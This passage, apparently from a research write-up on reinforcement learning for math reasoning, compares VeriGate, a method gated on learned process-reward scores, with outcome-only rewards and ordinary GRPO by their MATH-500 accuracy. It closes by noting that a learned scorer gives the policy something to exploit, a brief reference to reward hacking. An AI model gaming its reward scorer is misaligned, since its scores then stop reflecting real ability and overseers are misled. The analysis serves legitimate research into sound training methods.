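VeriGate is riskier because it uses a learned score on exactly the problems where the verifier cannot distinguish the responses. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on 2,969 problems that the model had failed in every attempt after one pass of ordinary training. Training on these problems with outcome rewards alone left accuracy on MATH-500 at 20.0%. VeriGate reached 35.0%, and the ungated product of PRM scores reached 36.4%. But ordinary GRPO reached 39.8% when trained on the full dataset, which also included problems the model could already solve. Adding easier problems may therefore help a model that rarely succeeds more than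 a process score would, and it gives the policy no new scorer to exploit.
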